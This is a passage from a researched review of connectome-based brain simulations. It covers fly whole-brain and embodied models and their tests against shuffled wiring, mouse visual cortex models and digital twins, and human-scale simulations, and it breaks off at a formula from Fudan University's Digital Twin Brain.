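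The BANC team also identified which muscles and organs the fly's neurons connect to, then simulated how signals spread through the wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. Sensory neurons in a body part most strongly influenced the neurons that control that same part, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The central brain influenced these local loops only weakly. If that is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what controls a fly's movements.

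### A whole-brain model with one free parameter

The best-known fly simulation appeared in the same month as FlyWire. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A human brain has about 675,000 times as many neurons. The model neurons differ only in their connections. Each rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

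The connectome supplies the strength of each connection. When neuron j spikes, it changes the input to neuron i by

w_ij = s_j · n_ij · 0.275 mV

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The input arrives after 1.8 milliseconds and fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly.

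For example, a spike that arrives through ten excitatory synapses adds 2.75 mV to the input, but the input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.43 mV. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. That would take a single spike through about 160 synapses, or a rapid series of spikes through fewer.

Like the worm modellers, Shiu and colleagues had to infer whether each synapse excites or inhibits. They used another group's software, which predicts each synapse's neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images. If most of a neuron's output synapses seemed to use GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. This rule is a simplification, because glutamate can also excite fly neurons. The rule also treats the 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, although these chemicals often act as neuromodulators.

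The 0.275 mV is the only free parameter. The team took the other values from earlier models and experiments, and chose this one using a feeding reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. The team set the parameter so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate.

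The team tuned the model to respond to sugar, so that response is not a test of the model. But the response does depend on the wiring, as MN9 fired in every simulation with the measured connection strengths and in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled. Computing power was not an obstacle, since simulating one second takes about five minutes on one thread of an ordinary processor.

### How often the predictions were right

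The researchers' largest experiment tested 106 types of neuron in the brain's main feeding area. Using a technique called optogenetics, they bred flies in which red light activates one chosen type, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this and the other 95 would not. It was right about 10 of the 11 and 91 of the 95.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be where some press accounts got the 95% accuracy they give for the whole model. The paper's overall figure is 91% of 164 predictions. Even that somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the 106 types don't move the proboscis. A model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that without this experiment the accuracy is 84%.

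Some of the remaining predictions are more impressive because they were surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but too weakly to overcome a strong sugar signal. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

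The model also correctly predicted a result about grooming, a behaviour the team had not used to set the free parameter. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, although one would expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal, but nobody had yet tested this mechanism in flies.

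The results didn't depend much on the value of the free parameter. Raising it by 30% gave 88% accuracy, and lowering it by 30% gave 85%. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### Resting activity, gap junctions and learning

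The neurons in Shiu's model are all silent until an experimenter stimulates some of them. Real neurons often fire at rest, and inhibitory neurons can act by quieting them, but inhibiting a silent neuron in the model does nothing. This is probably why the model fails to reproduce the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, which triggers feeding in living flies. Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron and so releasing the feeding circuit, which requires the second neuron to be firing already.

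The model also wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea relied on peptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced the amount of an enzyme that these cells need to make peptides, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced, which supports that explanation.

The model also has no gap junctions, because the electron microscope images don't show them. It ignores the shapes of neurons, how experience changes synapses, and whether the fly is hungry. Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it may handle precise timing poorly. Its identical cells also seem to fall short of the requirement that a minimal emulation include diverse cell types.

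### Training a network to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a different method to fill in what the connectome leaves out. They built a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it to detect motion in video, the way engineers train an artificial neural network. They kept recordings of neural activity out of the training so they could use them to test the model.

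The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The visual system repeats nearly the same small circuit for every facet of the eye, so the team assembled one copy from partial maps and tiled it 721 times. Many of these cells, like most of the worm's, don't spike, so the model uses a continuous voltage:

τ_i · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest,i + Σ_j w_ij · max(V_j, 0) + e_i

Here V_i is the voltage of neuron i, and e_i is its input from the eye, if any. The term max(V_j, 0) means that a neuron affects others only when its voltage is above zero. The weight w_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, multiplied by a sign and a scale factor.

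All connections between the same two cell types share a scale factor, and all cells of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. As a result, the network has only 734 free parameters instead of well over a million. A connection with ten synapses is exactly twice as strong as one with five between the same two types, and training sets the strength of each synapse.

During training, the network processed film clips while a second, smaller network estimated the motion in each scene from the model neurons' activity. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the main network had to detect motion by comparing present and past images.

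The researchers trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that performed best. They then compared the model neurons with results from 26 published studies. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The model's T4 and T5 cells, which are the fly's known motion detectors, also responded to edges moving in particular directions. The model made some errors, such as giving a cell type called Tm4 the wrong response to brief flashes.

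The team tested what the connectome contributed by removing parts of the information, and found that the model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the full wiring and random values for the 734 parameters, the model still separated light from dark but predicted motion responses poorly. When it was trained with only the average wiring between cell types, its predictions were also poor.

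Even together, these didn't always lead to one answer. Across the 50 versions, the T4 cells that should respond to upward motion did so in some, responded to downward motion in others and had no preferred direction in the rest. The versions with the correct direction did slightly better on the training task, but average error differed by only about 1% between the groups, which shows that a network with the right wiring can do a task almost as well by the wrong mechanism. A few recordings could settle such cases. In the model, knowing the preferred direction of this one cell type was enough to identify the correct responses of two others.

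### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had connected a "complete fruit fly brain emulation" to a virtual body. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and, eventually, a human brain. It had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work.

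Eon published a much more modest account on 10 March. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team, which includes Philip Shiu, described its work as an integration of existing models. The brain is Shiu's 2024 model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints that another group built from an X-ray scan of a fly. They exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

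1. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry signals out of the brain, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "walk forward".
4. Separate controllers carry out the commands by moving the joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

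The walking comes from the controllers, which developers had trained to imitate real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used only a handful of output neurons, including DNa01 and DNa02 for steering and MN9 for eating, and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. It also fed the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the brain, but called this input "decorative" because it barely affects the virtual fly's behaviour. The virtual fly can't yet flee from an approaching object.

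The brain model therefore mainly determines when the fly should groom, eat or turn. Shiu's team had already shown in 2024 that the model contains working circuits for feeding and grooming. Connecting it to a body still adds useful sensory feedback. But Eon's account includes no comparison with shuffled wiring, so it is hard to tell how much the foraging depends on the connectome.

"Full brain emulation" is a generous description of this system. Shiu's model may qualify as a minimal emulation, but nobody has shown that it is faithful. The virtual fly's body also relies on controllers that didn't come from the connectome. Eon itself wrote that the results "should not yet be interpreted as a proof that structure alone is sufficient".

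### An untrained nervous system in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues ran a stricter test of the NeuroMechFly body in October 2026. Their preprint uses the BANC map, so their network includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. They kept the parameters of Shiu's model and did no training. The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources across nine walled arenas.

The fly reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers changed which neurons connect, while preserving each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction with its senses cut off, it reached only 2%. So the navigation depended on both the measured wiring and continuous sensory feedback.

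However, the researchers wrote the steering rule by hand. A program compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates a turn. The brain supplies a single number, which Minnick and colleagues call valence, that sets how strongly the fly turns toward or away from the odour. In the intact fly, valence was about 1.41. When the team disabled the mushroom body, the smell-learning centre that produces valence, and fixed the number at 0.7, the fly again reached every source in a smaller test arena. The wiring carries the smell signal through several layers of neurons to produce a suitable number, which the rewired network mostly fails to do. But a constant can replace that number, so the experiment doesn't show that the connectome can compute a route.

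The team also tested 15 pathways with known functions outside the body, and seven met all its criteria. The failures often pointed to something missing from the map. For example, approaching objects activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers an escape jump, but the giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron for jumping. In living flies, gap junctions help connect the two. When the researchers added a connection to stand in for them, the pathway worked.

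They also gave the fly a simple form of learning, in which smelling an odour together with a simulated dopamine signal weakened certain outgoing synapses of its Kenyon cells. After training, the fly avoided the odour it had previously approached. But with the original wiring, it learned the same avoidance when the dopamine signal came without any odour. About 68% of the Kenyon cells were active whatever the fly smelled, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The researchers had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of their original strength before the fly learned only from pairing the signal with the odour. They also chose the learning rule and which synapses could change, so the result shows that the circuit can support learning under conditions that the connectome did not provide.

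### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

A simulated fly's lifelike behavior is weak evidence for its brain model if other parts of the simulation were trained to produce that behavior. Minnick and colleagues cite a study in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Comparing a brain model with copies whose connections have been shuffled can help show whether its particular wiring matters.

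In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for the leg circuits of two male flies, using about 10,000 neurons in each model. They stimulated two neurons that start forward walking and measured the activity of the opposing muscle groups that bend and straighten a joint. They compared each model with 30 rewired versions, some of which kept much of the original structure.

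Many rewired networks produced a rhythm as well as the real ones did, but none coordinated opposing muscle groups as well. The coordination score is the average of −ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two opposing muscle groups, so perfect alternation would score 1. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08.

The researchers traced the difference to neurons that excite one muscle group while inhibiting its opponent through an intermediate cell. When they swapped inputs between opposing groups, the coordination disappeared but the rhythm continued. This is good evidence that the exact wiring matters for coordination in the model. However, even the networks with the real wiring score far below perfect alternation, and the model has no body or sensory feedback. It also assumes that glutamate is inhibitory, and in earlier tests, treating it as excitatory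 removed some of the real wiring's advantage.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) points to a similar division in the fly larva's brain. It compares the wiring of 3,013 neurons with 1,000 rewired versions. The number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the network's overall response, while the exact wiring controls where particular inputs go.

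Training tends to make the comparison less clear. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller with the fly's wiring that was trained to move a simulated body. Its sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, whereas those in a random network behaved much alike. But the random network was a weak control because it matched the fly's only in its numbers of neurons and connections. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) applies a stricter control to Lappalainen's network, using random wiring that keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. Guan and colleagues report that the apparent advantage of the real wiring then largely disappeared. This doesn't undo Lappalainen's successful predictions about individual cells, but it is a reason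 not to treat good performance on a task as evidence for the wiring.

The fly's internal compass, the circuit that tracks which way it is facing, gave a similar result. According to *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), an earlier experiment trained a network with the fly's real wiring to hold a heading, which it did with a typical error of 1.7 degrees. It did better than 24 of 30 rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections, too few to establish an advantage. With one way of supplying the turning signal, all 30 rewired networks did better than the real wiring at updating the heading as the fly turned.

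Shuffling can also give a network an unfair advantage. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that two standard shuffling methods sent nearly 11% of the smell system's output straight to movement-related neurons, compared with 0.012% in the real fly. Simulated animals with this shortcut became better at finding food over 600 generations of artificial evolution. Adding the shortcut to the fly's own wiring also improved performance, so a shuffled network may outperform the real one only because the task rewards a quick reflex.

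The outcome may depend on neuron details that the connectome doesn't contain. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examines a fly learning model in which the activity of different Kenyon cell subtypes can vary. When the mix of active subtypes matched brain imaging, the model with real wiring learned at only one of 120 parameter settings, while two kinds of shuffled network learned at 34% and 28% of them. In a variant where one subtype was mostly inactive, the real wiring did better than the shuffled networks in every comparison. The preprint attributes the poor result to a flaw in the model, which is reasonable because real flies learn. But adjusting the neurons until the real wiring works may hide a mistake elsewhere in the model.

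### Fly connectomes and video games

Within days of the male map's release in September 2026, software engineers were using it to play video games. The Tom's Hardware article *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* described demonstrations of the connectome "being trained to play Doom" and Super Mario 64.

Training makes these demonstrations hard to interpret. A fly has no neurons for reading a game screen or pressing buttons, so a developer has to decide how images enter the network and how its activity controls the game. If training adjusts these links or the strengths of the connections between neurons, much of the skill could come from the training rather than the wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that artificial networks with very different wiring can learn the same task.

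It is therefore unknown how much the fly's wiring contributed to the gameplay. The engineers could find out by training shuffled versions of the connectome in the same way, for the same length of time, and checking whether they play worse.

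## Models of mouse cortex

Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain, but not a mouse's. Modellers have mostly worked on the mouse's cortex, especially the areas that process vision, because they can show a mouse a film and record how its neurons respond. Some researchers have measured a small piece of this tissue in as much detail as they can. Others have built biophysical simulations from the averaged results of many experiments. A third group has trained an artificial neural network to predict the recorded activity without copying the wiring.

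### Recording and mapping the same neurons

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists could not hope to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present what they call a first draft of such a dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The dataset comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the programme whose map Isbister and colleagues used to correct the inhibitory wiring in Blue Brain's model.

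All the data come from one male mouse. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston held its head still above a treadmill and showed it videos while they recorded its visual cortex by calcium imaging. They recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in four visual areas over 14 sessions in about a week. Each session lasted about 84 minutes and consisted mostly of ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes.

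The mouse then went to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where the team preserved its brain and cut the recorded tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People supervised the cutting around the clock for 12 days. Five electron microscopes then photographed the slices for six months. At Princeton, software traced the cells and found more than 200,000 of them, including supporting cells, and 524 million synapses. In a check against 8,611 synapses marked by hand, the software had found 89% of them, and 96% of its detections were real.

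The team still had to match the cells in the recordings to those in the electron microscope images. It used blood vessels and cell bodies that appear in both as landmarks, and aligned these with an average error of 3.8 micrometres, less than the width of a cell body. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these matches agreed with the experts' 89% of the time.

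With both kinds of data, researchers can ask whether neurons that do similar things are connected. For example, one neuron in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex has 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to a cell body the team could identify, and 365 lead to cells it had also recorded in the living mouse. For each of those 365, a researcher can compare what the sending and receiving cells respond to. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) compared thousands of pairs of neurons this way and found that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect, and that this "like-to-like" rule holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

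In flies, researchers can often record neurons in one animal and use the wiring of another, because a cell type usually has only a few neurons, which behave much the same in every fly. A cell type in mouse cortex includes a huge number of neurons, and they generally respond best to different stimuli, so one may respond best to vertical edges and its neighbour to horizontal ones. Bae and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure neurons' function and wiring in the same mouse, and that wiring rules based only on cell type aren't enough. This counts against models that connect neurons by type and position, as Blue Brain did for the rat.

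### How much of the map is finished

The automatic tracing works well for dendrites but much less well for axons, which are thinner. It assigned about 99% of the inputs it traced to the correct receiving cell. But people have checked and corrected the axons of only 1,433 (1.7%) of the 84,035 neurons that the team has separated from their neighbours, and some of those axons are still incomplete. For its study of wiring and function, the team corrected the full dendrites and axons of 85 excitatory neurons, about one in a thousand.

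Correcting one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week, so one axon takes between about a day and two weeks. At 500 edits a week, one person would need roughly 300 to 3,000 years to correct the axons of the remaining neurons in this cubic millimetre, which is one reason a connectome of the whole mouse brain would be so expensive. Software has already made more than 164,000 of the corrections.

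Crick also asked for the firing of every neuron. Calcium imaging is too slow to pick out single spikes in tens of thousands of cells at once, and the team recorded no inhibitory neurons. Many axons in the volume come from cells outside it. When the map appeared in April 2025, no electron microscope dataset from a mammal contained a complete cortical area.

### The Allen Institute's visual cortex model

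The Allen Institute published a working model of the mouse primary visual cortex in 2020, before the MICrONS map was available. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* describes how Billeh, Cai and colleagues built it by combining large experimental surveys with published measurements. The model has 230,924 neurons, and a human brain has about 370,000 times as many.

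The model has two versions, and each neuron has the same position and connections in both. One version consists entirely of point neurons. In the other, a central core of about 52,000 multi-compartment neurons is surrounded by a ring of about 179,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, the ring prevents artificial effects at the core's edge.

In *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits*, Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues (2020) write that they inferred the probability and strength of connections from a survey of the literature. Like the wiring in Blue Brain's model of rat cortex, the model's wiring is therefore typical of the species rather than copied from one animal's connectome.

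Unlike the rat model, this mouse model can take films as input. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the model's software, explains that 17,400 filters convert any video into spikes. The filters imitate 14 types of cell in the thalamus, with properties based on recordings. The researchers could therefore give the model the same films that awake mice had watched while Neuropixels probes, thin needles lined with electrodes, recorded spikes from their visual cortex.

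The team adjusted the connections until the model's activity resembled the recordings, so the resemblance is partly built in. The comparison between the two versions is more informative. They ended up with similar distributions of firing rates, even though only one has dendrites. This suggests that a modeller who only wants realistic firing rates can use the neurons without dendrites, which take less computing power to simulate.

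But firing rates are a coarse test. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources* (Rimehaug, Stasik et al., 2023) compared the detailed version with another measurement, current source density. Electrodes at different depths in the cortex pick up small voltages in the fluid between cells. Researchers use the way these voltages change with depth to calculate where current flows into and out of cells. Point neurons can't reproduce this pattern because they have no shape.

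The detailed model didn't reproduce it at first either, and the researchers had to adjust the model. Changing the strengths of synapses altered the firing rates but had little effect on the pattern of currents. Moving synapses to different parts of the dendrites changed the pattern of currents but had little effect on the firing rates. A model can therefore produce the right firing rates with its synapses in the wrong places, and only a second kind of measurement, such as the pattern of currents, will reveal the mistake.

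Other researchers have used the model to study mechanisms that are hard to observe in a living mouse. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) uses it to examine what happens when the flow of images past a mouse changes suddenly. In the model, a researcher can measure the synaptic current entering every neuron and determine how much comes from the eyes and how much from other cortical cells.

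### The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 computing nodes. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". The cortex contains only about a seventh of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the model.

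Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire, a technology news site, that each model neuron has hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. Arkhipov said such detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, commonly ran thousands of times slower than real time.

The neurons are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Publication*, a page about the program that solved the equations, identifies them as "perisomatic" models. In the Allen Institute's perisomatic models, the ion channels that produce spikes are at the cell body, and the dendrites only conduct current passively. The dendrites can therefore delay and weaken a signal but can't produce local spikes as real dendrites do.

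The model's data came from the Allen Cell Types Database, which describes individual neurons, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas. To make the atlas, researchers injected tracers into mouse brains and followed where the axons went. The atlas shows how strongly one region projects to another, but not which cells synapse with which. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the model's 26 billion synapses can't be copies of measured ones. The model also has relatively few synapses, about 2,900 per neuron, while the larger part of the MICrONS volume has about 4,000 for each neuron the team has separated.

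The university's announcement gives the simulation's size and describes its activity as lifelike, but it reports no comparison with recordings from living mice. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and the team hasn't yet given it detailed sensory input. The announcement suggests that scientists can use the model to study how Alzheimer's disease damages neural networks, but Arkhipov and his colleagues acknowledge that this would take much more work. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

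On this evidence, the Fugaku simulation is more an advance in computing than in neuroscience. Arkhipov thinks the same machine could hold a model of an entire macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. If so, the amount of detail computers can handle is growing much faster than the measurements needed to get it right.

### A digital twin of the visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, took the opposite approach. They trained a deep neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video, without giving it any information about which cells connect. It has four parts:

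- The perspective module uses the tracked position of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looks from where the mouse is.
- The modulation module takes in the mouse's running and the size of its pupil, which are signs of how alert it is.
- The core, by far the largest part, combines this information and extracts features from the video, such as edges and movement. It includes recurrent units, which carry information from earlier frames forward.
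- The readout converts the core's features into a prediction for each neuron.

In outline, the readout predicts the activity of neuron i at time t from the sum

r_i(t) = Σ_k w_ik · F_k(p_i, t)

Here F_k(p_i, t) is the strength of feature k at the location p_i, the part of the scene that neuron i responds to. The weight w_ik is how much the neuron's activity depends on that feature. All the neurons share the same core, so each one needs only its own location and list of weights.

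To score the predictions, the researchers calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity for videos that they kept out of the training. A perfect model would still score below 1, because a real neuron responds somewhat differently each time the mouse sees the same clip. The researchers estimate the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach, and divide by it:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

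If a model's correlation with a neuron is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5, the model scores 0.8. The researchers report the median score over all neurons. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of predictable variation that the model captures, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

The network was 25 to 46% more accurate than the previous best model when the team trained and tested it on that model's data. Individual design features made smaller differences. For instance, removing the perspective module reduced accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module by 2.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the network's performance to the amount of training data.

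One mouse can't supply that much data, because it loses interest and the recording drifts. The team therefore trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. It then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of recording from each new mouse was enough for a score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

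The shared core also helped with images unlike any in the training videos, including still photographs, flashing dots, clouds of moving dots and the drifting striped patches used in classic vision experiments. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the network scored above 0.55 on the striped patches, while a network trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. This is better evidence than a good score on more natural video, because a network that had merely learned the statistics of its training clips would probably fail on such different images.

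The team also made a twin of the MICrONS mouse. The recordings from that animal were shorter, and networks trained on them alone had median scores between 0.48 and 0.65. The shared core raised these to between 0.58 and 0.76. Mapping the brain required killing the mouse, but researchers can still run new films through its twin and look up the wiring of the neurons predicted to respond.

### Copying wiring and predicting activity

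In the Allen Institute's visual cortex model, a researcher can switch off one class of inhibitory neurons and watch the effect spread. The result may be wrong, because the connections are inferred, but she can trace how the model produced it and test each step in a living mouse. She can't run this experiment on the twin, because its training data contain only excitatory neurons and the units in its core don't correspond to cells.

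If she instead wants to know how a particular neuron in a particular mouse will respond to a new film, the twin is much more useful. It can predict that neuron's response, and its developers have measured how accurate such predictions tend to be. No neuron in the Allen or Fugaku models corresponds to that cell. The MICrONS map can show her many of the cell's inputs, but not how the cell will respond to the film.

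In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the twin is a simulation, since it reproduces outputs by different internal means. It still contains some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues could predict a neuron's anatomical type from the functional properties the twin had learned for it, and related studies used the same model to predict which neurons connect. The connection predictions fit the like-to-like rule, which says that cells with similar responses are more likely to be connected. But a tendency across thousands of pairs doesn't identify which synapses make a particular neuron fire.

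The two approaches could eventually merge, as they did in Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system. MICrONS has the right kind of data for a similar model of mouse cortex, but so few of its axons are finished that most of the connections between excitatory cells would be missing or unreliable. It also covers only one animal. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine structure and function from one individual "exceptionally rare". They expect that researchers will be able to map larger brains long before they can record most of the cells in them.

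### Whether the models see, decide or learn

The Allen Institute's visual cortex model has come closest to performing a task. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, trained the version with point neurons and found that it could solve several visual tasks, even when the images were very noisy. Some of the tasks required combining information that arrived at different times. So a network with the cell types and general layout of mouse visual cortex can be trained to make visual judgements.

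However, a training algorithm used an error signal from outside the network to adjust the model's connection strengths for the tasks. The researchers chose the tasks and decided which network activity counted as an answer. A mouse learns from rewards and the results of its own movements, and its choices involve many brain areas besides the primary visual cortex. The experiment shows what the circuit can do after suitable training, which is a lower standard than behaving like a mouse.

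The twin reproduces part of the brain activity that accompanies seeing, but it doesn't use that activity for anything. It receives the real mouse's running as an input instead of generating that behavior itself. The Fugaku model has no body either, and its published version receives almost no visual input.

Neither the twin nor the Fugaku model learns from experience. The Fugaku model's synapses have no plasticity, and the twin's connections stay fixed once the researchers have fitted it to a mouse. The twin's recurrent units retain information about the film it is shown, but only briefly.

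## Models at the scale of the human brain

The Fugaku simulation of mouse cortex has nearly 10 million neurons. Other teams have run networks thousands of times larger and described them as human-scale. The term refers only to size: the network has about as many neurons as a human brain (86 billion), about as many synapses (at least 100 trillion), or both. These networks mostly consist of simple point neurons, and a computer draws the connections between them at random, within limits set by anatomy or brain scans.

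### IBM's "cat-scale" cortex

In November 2009 researchers from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. It ran on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*). It had about 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, according to a survey of large simulations in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

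IBM's team had already run networks the size of a mouse's and a rat's cortex. The project's leader, Dharmendra Modha, told TechNewsWorld that a cat was the best they could do with the supercomputer available, and the cat-sized network filled the machine's entire memory. One simulated second took 643 seconds if the neurons fired once a second on average, and longer if they fired more often, although the article described the simulation as "near real-time".

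A few days later Henry Markram sent an open letter rejecting Modha's claims and calling the paper a hoax, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported. The accusation was unfair to the paper, which compared the network with a cat's cortex only in its numbers of neurons and synapses, and which won a Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing. The publicity claimed more than the paper did. Modha (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, announced progress toward a computer system that "simulates the way the brain works", but a network sized to fill a computer's memory is no evidence of that. Markram was also a competitor who had made his own ten-year promise only four months earlier.

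IBM next claimed, in 2012, to have simulated about 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for the human brain. Its program, Compass, simulated TrueNorth, IBM's design for a neuromorphic chip. Lu and colleagues list one Compass run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which ran 388 times slower than real time. That is about 250 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,100 in the human brain even by the low estimate. The run simulated 256 million copies of a chip component, arranged according to the connections of a macaque's brain.

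### Two simulations on the K computer

The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2013) announced a simulation of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on its K computer. Markus Diesmann of the Jülich research centre led the team, which used the NEST program. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The simulation tested whether the software could handle a network of that size. The team had connected the neurons at random, and RIKEN said it did not intend the simulation to provide new insights.

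Yamazaki and colleagues later used the same computer to simulate a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. They came much closer to the human number of neurons by leaving out the cortex. The simulation's speed is usually given as 578 times slower than real time, although Lu and colleagues list it as 416 times slower.

The cerebellum is the easiest large part of the brain to simulate. Its circuit repeats in a regular pattern, so a program can cut it into tiles and give one to each processor. Its neurons also have few synapses. Lu and colleagues put the average at about 85 per neuron, so 68 billion neurons would have about 5.8 trillion synapses. The model has about 80% as many neurons as a human brain, but a real cerebellum of that size would have less than 6% of the brain's synapses, even by the lowest estimate.

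### Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to base a network of 86 billion neurons on scans of an individual, the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng. Their Digital Twin Brain has 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second, because the processors had to deliver more spikes.

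Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* how they turned MRI scans into a network. The scans divide the brain into cubes called voxels, here 3 millimetres wide. The team gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter, about 830,000 for a typical voxel in the cortex.

Diffusion MRI then determined the connections between voxels. If D_ab is the strength of the fibre connection that the scan shows between voxels a and b, the share of a's long-range connections that involves b is

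p_ab = D_ab / Σ_c D_ac

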